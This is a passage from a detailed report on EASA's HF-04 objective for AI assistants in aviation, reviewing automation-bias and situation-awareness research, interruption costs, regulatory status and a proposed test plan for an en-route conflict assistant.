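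| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions even though perfectly reliable evidence was on the same screen. They also missed far more of the unannounced events than people who had no aid and had to keep looking. Long runs of correct advice can't be the whole explanation, because the aid was wrong on about one event in eight.

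The aid still improved overall performance, but the students' checking added less than one correct response in 100. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but made mistakes on 5 of the 88 that it got right.

The next experiment tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either figure. A journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result.

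The experiment's failure to find an effect makes a large benefit from a second person unlikely. Participants followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had independently followed that share, and either could have stopped the other, the pairs would have followed about 29%, or 1.8 out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. The co-pilots had the same screen and the same aid as the pilots, and they also had multiplication problems to do.

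The participants were students with no training in working as a crew. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which pilots worked in pairs and automation bias persisted, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots in airline-style cockpits with modern displays had opportunities to make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people.

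The same pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Interviews are therefore an unreliable way for an applicant to find out whether pilots checked the evidence, since a pilot may sincerely report seeing an indication that never appeared.

### Controllers with imperfect conflict aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar pattern among experienced controllers. They tested an aid that predicted conflicts in simulated airspace where pilots chose their own routes. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. A single conflict is not enough to estimate how often controllers would accept an error.

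Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested controllers on mixed traffic, in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. Controllers found conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance on the main task declined significantly when the aid was imperfect. This happened even though they seem to have recognised the imperfect aid's weakness, since they felt more confident about working without it than without the reliable one.

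Rovira and Parasuraman also compared aids that tended to miss conflicts with aids that tended to give false alarms. Performance was marginally worse with the aids that missed conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe's experiment found a difference in the same direction for student pilots. When an aid misses a conflict, HF-04 offers no protection because the system never requests a check, so the controller has nothing to approve or refuse.

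All of this evidence comes from simulations. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operation automates controllers' decision-making. So there is no service record for estimating how many of an AI's bad clearances a working controller would stop.

### Where people resist bad advice

Newer studies of AI advice are more encouraging, particularly about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies in which experts did a task from their own work, three found much weaker automation bias and four found none.

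That is a reason to distrust acceptance rates measured on students. But Olson and Sarter's experiment with airline pilots showed that expertise isn't always enough.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

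These low figures count only people whose first answer differed from the AI's, so they leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a similar measure, which counts correct judgements that wrong advice overturns. This isolates the AI's influence well, but a bad landing gear decision gets through whether the AI persuaded the pilot or the pilot was wrong from the start, so an applicant needs the total of both kinds of error.

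The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Refusing a proposed turn takes more work than approving it, so the design in the en-route example encourages approval, especially from a tired controller.

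### What the remedies cost

In Skitka's crew experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every message had no effect on either kind of error, and neither did telling participants that they *must* verify. Teaching them about automation bias and how to avoid it reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. That is a worthwhile improvement for a few minutes of training, but participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training had no effect on omission errors.

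Planted errors could make such training more convincing. An instructor could put four bad proposals among 40 in a simulator session, then show each controller which ones they approved. At 30 seconds per proposal, this would take 20 minutes plus the discussion. It would also interrupt the run of correct advice, at least for that day. Skitka's training only described errors to people, so the benefit of planting them is a reasonable guess. Planting errors during real operations would be dangerous and might teach pilots to distrust good requests.

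Asking for the person's judgement first is a direct way to address the influence of the system's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* used this order and found little over-acceptance, but it doesn't show how participants would have done if they had seen the advice first. Some pilots in the diversion study ignored the recommendations until they had reached their own decision, then used them to confirm it. Several pilots suggested a lighter version, in which they enter their criteria before the system recommends an airport.

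The cost is time, and the en-route example shows how much it can matter. Suppose the controller normally accepts 60% of bad turns, and thinking first would halve this but take another 15 seconds. The system sends the turn unless the controller vetoes it in time, so an unfinished check counts as acceptance. With the earlier assumptions about how much controllers' times vary, these are the shares of bad turns that go out:

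| System sends the turn at | Controller sees the proposal first | Controller judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 60% | 41% |
| 40 seconds | 66% | 79% |

With the later deadline, the remedy stops about a third of the bad turns that would otherwise have been issued, but with the earlier one it makes the check worse because most controllers run out of time. A designer could reserve the remedy for decisions with minutes to spare, such as a diversion or a change to the landing sequence.

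Showing evidence instead of a verdict takes less time if the evidence is short. A gear request could display "Speed 195, limit 220" and let the pilot draw the conclusion. But the students in Skitka's experiments had the evidence in front of them and often didn't use it, so displaying it isn't enough. It probably has to be the first thing the pilot sees, close to the button, and take less time to read than accepting a verdict would. Some decisions need more than two numbers, and a longer display brings back the 20 seconds of reading that made the en-route intervention late.

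Of these remedies, only an independent source of data deals with a shared faulty sensor. It can be expensive to install and certify, and when two sources disagree, someone has to work out which is right. For landing gear, simple software could compare the airspeed from a second sensor with the gear's speed limit and block the request if the aircraft is too fast. This takes none of the pilot's time and doesn't depend on vigilance.

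Such a rule catches only the errors it covers. If half of the AI's gear errors involve excessive speed and the rule stops 98% of those, total errors fall by 49%. The pilot still has to catch the other half, such as lowering the gear much too early. Practice without the system may help, since people who detect conflicts better by hand also tend to intervene faster and more accurately when automated conflict detection fails. But that practice requires simulator time, or periods when the pilot or controller works without the automation and has a higher workload.

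## Keeping situation awareness once cross-checks are in place

Under HF-04, the end user should also still understand the flight or the traffic once cross-checks are a regular part of the work. Users can lose that understanding by doing too little, because they have few reasons to follow the situation closely when a system makes the decisions. They can also lose it by answering too many requests, because each one takes their attention away from something else. Cutting the number of requests reduces these interruptions but can make users even less involved.

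### Out of the loop

A pilot flying by hand is part of a control loop, reading the instruments, moving the controls and seeing how the aircraft responds. When automation takes over, the pilot leaves the loop and mostly watches. If the automation then fails, the pilot may be slow to notice, and needs more time to work out what the aircraft is doing before acting. In the en-route example with a veto, the controller had 25 seconds to spare, so a controller who first needs 30 seconds to rebuild a picture of the traffic would miss the deadline.

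In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that reasons from stored specialist knowledge. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people took in information without having to work anything out from it.

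Approving a decision is more passive than making one. A controller who plans a turn has to look at all the traffic nearby, but one who approves a turn may look only at the two aircraft in the request. After an hour of approvals, the controller may know little about the rest of the sector.

Researchers call the general pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. More automation helps while it works, but performance suffers more when it fails. The main statistical support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely other measures followed that ranking. A correlation of +1 means that a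 measure always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 |

The loss of awareness is much less certain than the gain in routine performance. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average effect was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. Results differ even between experiments by the same researcher, with a correlation between automation and awareness of −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris but +0.60 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999).

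The meta-analysis also suggested that failures do most harm when the automation goes beyond analysing information and chooses the action. Among experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure is uncertain because only two of them seem to have measured performance after a failure. If the boundary is real, failures of every system that HF-04 covers are of the more harmful kind, because the objective applies once the system has taken a decision.

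### Does this happen to experts?

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, with a computer system that helped them carry out procedures. The operators' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear. In a reply to another critic, they argue that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in a control room.

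Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test:

- The part that failed was a valve in the simulated plant, while the automation itself kept working.
- The awareness questions asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- There were only eight crews, possibly too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses after a failure.
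- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

The objection about the valve is weaker for aviation than it may seem, because a pilot may have to handle an engine failure while an AI-based assistant works perfectly. The finding that automation did not make operators worse at handling a fault in the plant is therefore useful. The objection about the awareness questions is more serious, because a pilot can know that airspeed is important without knowing that it has just dropped by 20 knots.

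Automation may also protect awareness by freeing attention while weakening it by reducing involvement. In Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, an experiment on rail signalling, perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption. Lower workload should help people keep track of the situation. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness dropped by about 20% as workload rose among people operating uncrewed vehicles. Which effect is larger could depend on what people do with the freed attention, which might explain some of the disagreement between experiments.

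### What an interruption costs

People need time to find their place when they return to an interrupted task. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. A request to validate a turn is demanding by design, because the controller has to think about the turn to check it.

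People sometimes don't resume an interrupted task at all. Resuming it depends on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2009) examines three reasons why prospective memory may fail after an interruption. The interruption may divert attention so abruptly that the person never forms a clear intention to come back. New demands may arrive as soon as it ends, leaving no time to notice reminders of the old task. The end of an interruption is also often not distinctive enough to act as a reminder itself.

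All three could affect the pilot who forgets a new altitude while answering a landing gear request, especially if the controller calls again just after the pilot approves it. In a presentation on cockpit incidents, Dodhia and Dismukes (2005) link interruptions to missed checklist items, an approach to the wrong runway and emergency slides that crews forgot to disarm. In Detroit in 1987, a call from air traffic control interrupted a crew's checks before they had verified the flaps, and the takeoff that followed was fatal.

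Short interruptions look less alarming in experiments on simulated air traffic control. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) had 78 students manage a sector for 32 five-minute trials. In each trial, the students had to remember to press a different key from usual when handing one aircraft over to the next sector. In half the trials, a second sector replaced the first for 27 seconds, and the students had to manage it instead.

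The interruption did not affect how quickly or accurately the students performed the unusual handover. They were more likely to forget it, however, as the time they had to remember it increased from 37 to 117 seconds. While remembering the instruction, they also detected conflicts less accurately and were slower at routine handovers. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an interruption when the display reminds them of what they were doing. The aircraft was still on the screen when the students returned, and it flashed when ready for handover.

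A pilot who only half remembers an altitude has no such flashing symbol as a reminder. But experts may do better than students. Wilson, discussing an earlier pair of experiments (2018) in PsyPost's *study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, said that trained controllers would be far less likely to forget deferred tasks.

### Adding up the requests

A single request may cost little, but the total can be large. The share of a person's time that cross-checks take up is:

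*share of time = requests per hour × (handling time + resumption time) / 3,600*

In the en-route example, the controller takes 30 seconds to notice, understand and judge a proposed turn. Suppose it then takes 10 seconds to get back to the previous task, and that reading an explanation adds 20 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Handling only | With resumption | With resumption and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
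| 6 | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 20 | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| 40 | 33% | 44% | 67% |

If other work already takes 70% of the controller's time, 20 requests an hour bring the total to 92%, leaving very little time for anything unexpected. With the explanations, the total is 103%, so the controller has to skip something. The easiest tasks to skip are the routine traffic scans that keep awareness up to date.

An hourly average understates the load at the busiest times. If half of the 20 requests arrive in the busiest 15 minutes, they take up 44% of the controller's time in that period, when other work is also heaviest. If requests arrive at random, there is about a 20% chance that the next one will come within 40 seconds, before the controller has recovered from the last.

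The designer should compare the work of checking with the work the system saves. If a controller takes 45 seconds to plan a turn unaided, a 40-second check saves only 5 seconds. With the explanation, the check takes 15 seconds longer than planning the turn unaided, and the controller gets less practice and probably a poorer picture of the traffic.

### Measuring awareness and workload

An applicant can't observe awareness directly, and each common measure captures only part of it.

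| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks about the situation | Information that the person doesn't remember but could find at a glance |
| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | The experimenter asks questions while the task continues and times the answers | The person's normal awareness, because a question can draw attention to something they had overlooked |
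| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | The person rates their own understanding and the demands on their attention | Anything the person doesn't know they have missed |
| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | The person rates six aspects of workload, such as mental demand, time pressure and effort | Short peaks, and whether the person understood the situation |
| Eye tracking | A camera records where the person looks | Whether the person understood what they saw |

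SAGAT questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels. After the landing gear request, the experimenter could freeze the simulation and ask the pilot what the airspeed is, whether it is too high for this point in the approach, and whether it will fall below the target in the next 30 seconds.

The freeze is also an interruption, which makes SAGAT awkward for studying interruptions. A pilot who has just spent a minute answering questions may resume the approach differently from one who hasn't. Operators can't use SAGAT on a real flight either. SPAM avoids the freeze, but it adds questions to a task that may already contain too many. And a slow answer could mean that the pilot was unaware or just busy.

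*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, finds the most extensive evidence of validity for methods that ask factual questions, especially SAGAT. It casts much more doubt on self-ratings such as SART. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the factual methods, but most found no significant correlation. Of the 38 measures the review identified, researchers had used only nine with pilots.

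The way SART works explains part of the gap. In its short form, the person rates understanding, demand on attention and supply of attention from 1 to 7, and the score is:

*SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)*

Suppose a pilot flying without an assistant rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, which gives a score of 3. With an assistant, the pilot rates demand at 2 and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The score rises to 7, although the pilot reports understanding the situation no better. An applicant could easily mistake this drop in workload for a gain in awareness.

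People also can't report what they never noticed. A pilot who missed a new altitude may feel fully aware until the controller asks about it. The outcome can affect the rating too, because someone who landed without trouble tends to assume they knew what was going on. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, but recognised hazards more slowly than people driving with their hands on the wheel.

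Self-ratings are still useful because a pilot who feels unaware may ask for help or slow down, while one who feels aware probably won't. A self-rating much higher than tested awareness is therefore itself a warning, because that pilot is unlikely to look for what they have missed.

Good awareness scores don't guarantee good performance. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) discusses the concern that awareness may not capture enough of the mental processes behind performance. An applicant who measures only awareness could miss a pilot who knows the aircraft is too fast but reacts too late.

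### The system's own picture

Three objectives in Issue 02 concern the system's information about the situation and how the system shares it with the end user. Under HF-01, the system should build a "situation representation", the machine's equivalent of awareness. EASA wants the system to have the relevant data however the tasks are divided, to have it for long enough to build an accurate representation, and to have enough computing power to process it in a time the end user would accept.

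Under HF-02, the system should reinforce the end user's situation awareness. EASA notes that a machine can monitor far more data than a person can, and that the person doesn't need all of it. The system should therefore select what to show based on the phase of the operation, what the person is doing, and what they have asked for to support a current or future task.

In the landing gear example, a filter for the approach could show the airspeed, the gear limit and the distance to the runway, and hide the fuel needed to reach another airport. That is sensible until the pilot has to break off the landing and needs to know how long the aircraft can stay in the air. Filtering by current task also fails if the system misjudges what the pilot is doing. A safer filter would keep a few critical items visible at all times and let the pilot bring back the rest with one action. The National Academies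 similarly suggest that military teams use shared displays on which people can turn other roles' information on and off.

Under HF-03, the system should support shared situation awareness. EASA says that this shared awareness should reflect the end user's awareness, and that the system should be able to modify its picture of the situation when the end user asks. This lets a controller tell the system about a storm that a pilot has just reported. But taken literally, the guidance could also let a mistaken person erase the disagreement that would have revealed the mistake. If the pilot believes the aircraft is at 4,000 feet and the system has it at 3,000, the system shouldn't just adopt the pilot's figure. It could show both values and their sources until someone resolves the difference.

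Sharing also requires some idea of what the other party knows. The National Academies describe separate models of the task, the teammate and oneself, which all need updating as the situation changes. A system could use eye tracking to estimate whether the pilot has seen the airspeed. If it then stopped displaying the airspeed, it might do so before the pilot had understood the reading, or just when the pilot needed to check it again.

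### Trials with pilots and controllers

European projects have begun to test AI assistants with professionals, but published awareness scores are scarce. One project, HAIKU, has run simulations with licensed pilots and controllers, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Its prototypes include the startle assistant, the remote-tower assistant, and one that helps a crew choose another airport when bad weather or a closure prevents a landing. The paper draws 165 requirements from the project, which are useful for design but don't show how much awareness pilots kept.

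HAIKU's startle assistant helps the pilot notice an instrument by highlighting it, but the pilot still has to understand what the instrument shows. HAIKU's tower assistant puts the controller close to the passive role in which Endsley and Kiris found a loss of awareness, so a good test would include a failure after a long quiet period.

JARVIS, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, included situation awareness in its cockpit trial and is also developing assistants for control rooms and airports. In a 25-minute workshop, the project asked 20 people working on its assistants about their concerns. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and concludes that current levels of automation are still insufficient for effective teaming. It also warns that users who trust an assistant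 too little may end up checking it on top of doing their own job.

There is more evidence on workload. For example, Cartocci and colleagues found lower workload with their heatmap. But workload could fall because participants understood the traffic more easily or because they had stopped examining it, and only a test of what they knew about the traffic could show which.

The news report *Forschungszentrum* (2026) describes a third project, in which the German Aerospace Center has developed a digital air traffic controller and an assistant for pilots. The headline presents the project as a way to make controllers more productive. Higher productivity can undo gains in situation awareness. If an assistant frees a quarter of a controller's time and the provider then assigns that controller a third more aircraft, the controller is as busy as before and has more traffic to keep track of.

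### Grouping, waiting and summaries

Grouping requests saves time because the controller has to return to the earlier task only once per group. With 20 requests an hour in groups of four, the controller spends 120 seconds on each group and 10 seconds resuming the earlier task. The total falls from 22% of the hour to 18%. If resuming takes 20 seconds because the interruption is longer, the total falls only to 19%.

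Grouping requests brings a small gain for a considerable risk. It takes the controller's attention off the rest of the traffic for two minutes at a time, during which an airliner at 450 knots covers 15 nautical miles. It also delays the requests. If one arrives every three minutes, the first in each group waits nine minutes for the fourth, far too long for a conflict predicted two minutes ahead. Grouping suits decisions that are related and not urgent, such as several changes to a landing sequence that the controller would want to judge together.

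Another option is to hold a request until the person finishes their current task. This should help with the abrupt loss of attention that Dodhia and Dismukes describe, since a pilot who has already entered the altitude no longer has to remember to do it. Some endpoints are easy to detect, such as the end of a radio call or the completion of a checklist, but the equipment has no record of others, such as when a controller finishes planning a turn.

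As with waiting for a gap in a conversation, the delay needs a limit. In the en-route example with a veto, holding the request for 10 seconds cuts the controller's spare time from 25 seconds to 15. For the landing gear, the system could choose a quiet moment over several miles of the approach.

If the system holds a request back, the person has nothing to remember, but pressing a "later" button leaves them with a deferred task like the one in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, longer delays led to more forgetting, and keeping the task in mind made conflict detection less accurate. A postponed request should therefore stay visible and become more prominent as its deadline approaches. A cue a few seconds before the full request could also help. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra time before an interruption helped people resume simple tasks faster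 and make better decisions in complex ones.

A brief summary after an action can restore some of the situation awareness the pilot has lost. For the landing gear, the most useful summary would include what is about to happen, as in "Gear down, speed below target in 20 seconds without thrust". At 3 seconds each, 20 such summaries take less than 2% of an hour, if they don't interrupt anything. They should stay on the display so the pilot can read them when ready.

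A controller returning from a check also needs to know what has changed elsewhere. A summary such as "1 new aircraft, 1 descending" could list the changes, with both aircraft marked on the radar display. But controllers might start relying on these summaries instead of scanning the traffic, leaving them further out of the loop. Researchers could test for this by omitting an important change from the summary and measuring how long controllers take to find it.

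None of these remedies helps much when a person has too little to do. The system could address that by leaving some decisions to the person. If planning a turn takes 45 seconds and checking one takes 40, as in the earlier calculation, a controller who handles 20 turns an hour and plans four of them spends only 20 extra seconds an hour. Planning those four turns would require the controller to look at the surrounding traffic and work out a solution. That four turns an hour would be enough to keep the controller aware of the traffic is a guess, but it would be worth testing because it takes so little extra time.

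## How an applicant shows that the requirement is met

HF-04 is not yet law, but an applicant may still have to show that it is met. EASA can apply material from the Concept Paper to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a particular point for one certification. The applicant then needs evidence that real pilots or controllers can deal with the system's requests in time, including requests that are wrong.

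### The state of the rules

| Document | Published | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, containing HF-04 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
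| Second NPA | Planned as of September 2026 | Adapts the general rules to each area of aviation | In preparation |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first NPA contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the starting point, so the substance of HF-04 could well carry over. However, EASA's announcements of the NPA and of Issue 03 don't mention HF-04, so it may have been dropped or reworded. A drone website's summary of the NPA, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, lists a section on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, which covers explanations, shared situation awareness, changing task allocation and error management. An applicant should treat the 2024 wording of HF-04 as provisional and look first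 in DS.AI.170 for a successor.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI-based system can be and prevents systems from continuing to learn in service. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This exclusion could make cross-checks more important than HF-04 suggests. A bad turn from the en-route assistant could end in a collision, but only if the controller, the conflict alert and TCAS all fail to prevent it. An applicant might therefore rely on the controller's check to argue that the assistant's failures are less than catastrophic, and would then need strong evidence that the check works.

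Issue 03 raises a different problem at Level 3. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate automated system monitors instead. A request for validation makes little sense under delegated oversight because no person is there to answer it.

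Applicants may have time to prepare. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 system to be approved before 2035. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current phase of EASA's work, which includes the rulemaking, runs from 2024 to 2027. Rules could therefore exist for years before anyone approves a system that has to request a cross-check. Some products also avoid the question of requesting cross-checks. One cockpit assistant that EASA showed at its September 2026 conference compares options for the crew, and its maker says "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

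### The EU AI Act and the FAA

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Like HF-04, the article does not specify any times. It also leaves out HF-04's condition that the person keeps track of the wider situation after a check.

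An avionics manufacturer doesn't have to show compliance with Article 14 directly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA's rulemaking is meant to take these requirements into account. Waller shows EASA moving over-reliance on AI from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives. The move would put automation bias alongside cross-checks, where an applicant could test the two together.

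In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending both the AI Act and the aviation regulation, and delaying the high-risk obligations. An applicant should therefore work from the current consolidated texts. The Act's dates matter less in aviation than in most industries, because the binding detail will come from the aviation rules.

In the United States, the FAA has published a roadmap for the safety assurance of AI. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes the roadmap as more concerned with safety than with human factors, and notes that it opposes treating AI as a person, which fits awkwardly with EASA's language of human-AI teams. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists separate human factors guidance from 2025 on AI in FAA systems. A manufacturer that wants approval from both EASA and the FAA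 could run one set of trials, but the FAA probably won't organise its questions around HF-04.

### Flight decks and air traffic control

An applicant for a cockpit system starts with CS 25.1302, an established rule in EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes. It requires a flight deck design that does not lead crews into errors and that helps them manage the errors they still make. Crews must be able to use information in a way that suits the urgency of the task, and to intervene in a way that suits the task. US rules include a very similar requirement with the same number. EASA considers CS 25.1302 and its guidance a valid basis for Level 1 systems, and can add requirements to that basis for Level 2.

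The guidance covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and the management of crew errors. EASA notes that the probability of a crew error is impossible to predict. An applicant for a landing gear assistant would therefore watch pilots fly realistic approaches and look for errors that the design encourages, such as approving a request without checking the speed. A failure rate from those flights would be useful, but the rule doesn't require one.

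Air traffic control has no equivalent. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers air traffic management, deals with fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances, but not with human factors in equipment design. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the change, including the "human elements". EASA points out that this assessment considers people from a safety perspective, but not necessarily from a human factors one. For example, a provider could show that a controller is available to veto each turn without testing whether the controller can read the proposal in time.

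EASA refers air traffic applicants to two existing methods, EUROCONTROL's human factors case and the Human Performance Assessment Process from the SESAR research programme. The second breaks four topics (roles and responsibilities, the interface, teams and communication, and the transition to operations) into detailed, measurable requirements. The applicant states what should be true of the new system and attaches evidence for each claim. For the en-route assistant, one claim about roles might be that controllers know they are responsible for stopping a bad turn. One about the interface might be that they can see how much time is left without searching for it.

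This gap may close, because EASA's terms of reference list the rules on air traffic management, controller licensing and ground equipment among those it intends to amend. For now, an air traffic applicant has more freedom than a cockpit applicant to choose a method, but less assurance that the authority will accept the result.

### The HAIKU requirements

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives applicants in both domains a checklist of 165 requirements, 51 of which also appear in EASA's guidance. The requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready to use the system. Ten concern human oversight, 12 shared situation awareness, 13 explanations, and 13 errors and failures.

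The HAIKU project applied the checklist to three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually spending a full day with each design team. The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues. The team had to consider whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts during an emergency, how the pilot would know whether it was on, and how the pilot would keep a strategic overview while following its cues. These issues relate directly to HF-04's conditions, and fixing them is much cheaper before a full simulation than after one.

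The paper also suggests making cross-checks more informative by having the interface show the options the AI rejected and the data it ignored. The interface could also give the person an overview of the system's safety that the AI has not filtered, which would help with errors that the AI and its user would otherwise share. Both additions would take more time to read.

HUCAN, another European research project, has worked on certifying advanced automation in air traffic management. The applicant still has to measure how many bad turns a controller will accept, because no checklist or certification framework can show that.

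### A test plan for the en-route assistant

The en-route assistant predicts a loss of separation 120 seconds ahead and sends its proposed turn after 55 seconds unless the controller vetoes it. A test of this design could use 20 licensed controllers who had no part in developing it. They would first train with the assistant until their response times stopped improving. Each would then work three one-hour sessions with the assistant and three without, in varying order. The two sets of sessions would have similar traffic, and each set would include one very busy session.

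With 20 proposals an hour, each controller would see 60, of which three would be wrong. Across all the controllers, that makes 1,200 proposals and 60 wrong ones. Each controller would get one of each kind:

| Wrong proposal | What the controller could notice |
|---|---|
| The turn creates a conflict with a third aircraft | The third aircraft is on the radar display |
| The turn takes the aircraft into a storm | Another pilot reported the storm by radio 10 minutes earlier |
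| The turn is too small to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart | The display shows the predicted separation |

The storm is the hardest error to catch because the evidence is in the controller's memory, not on the screen. The order of the errors should vary so that about a third of the controllers face each kind in the busy session. If the storm always appeared in a quiet hour, the applicant might wrongly conclude that controllers catch it easily.

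For some situations, the applicant should demonstrate what happens rather than give a failure rate. These include two proposals arriving together, the link to the controller failing, TCAS giving a pilot an instruction during the countdown, and the assistant missing a conflict. Another test would have an aircraft climb unexpectedly, so that the assistant detects the conflict only 80 seconds ahead. The steps after the decision take 65 seconds, which leaves the controller 15 seconds to make a judgement that takes 30 on average. The design fails this test if the assistant still makes an ordinary request for validation, however well a particular controller copes.

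The applicant should fix the pass criteria before the first session. These are invented, but they show the form:

| Question | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Does the controller decide in time? | At least 95% of decisions on wrong proposals take no more than 50 seconds |
| Does the controller stop wrong turns? | Controllers let through no more than 5% of wrong proposals |
| Does the controller still know the traffic? | Awareness scores are no more than 5 percentage points lower than without the assistant |
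| Do controllers do better with the assistant? | Fewer bad turns per 1,000 conflicts than without it |

The 50-second limit leaves 5 seconds before the turn instruction goes out. The applicant must count an unfinished check as a failure, even if the controller would have refused the turn a moment later. Because the schedule leaves no time to repeat a radio call, the applicant would also need separate evidence that pilots nearly always hear the first call.

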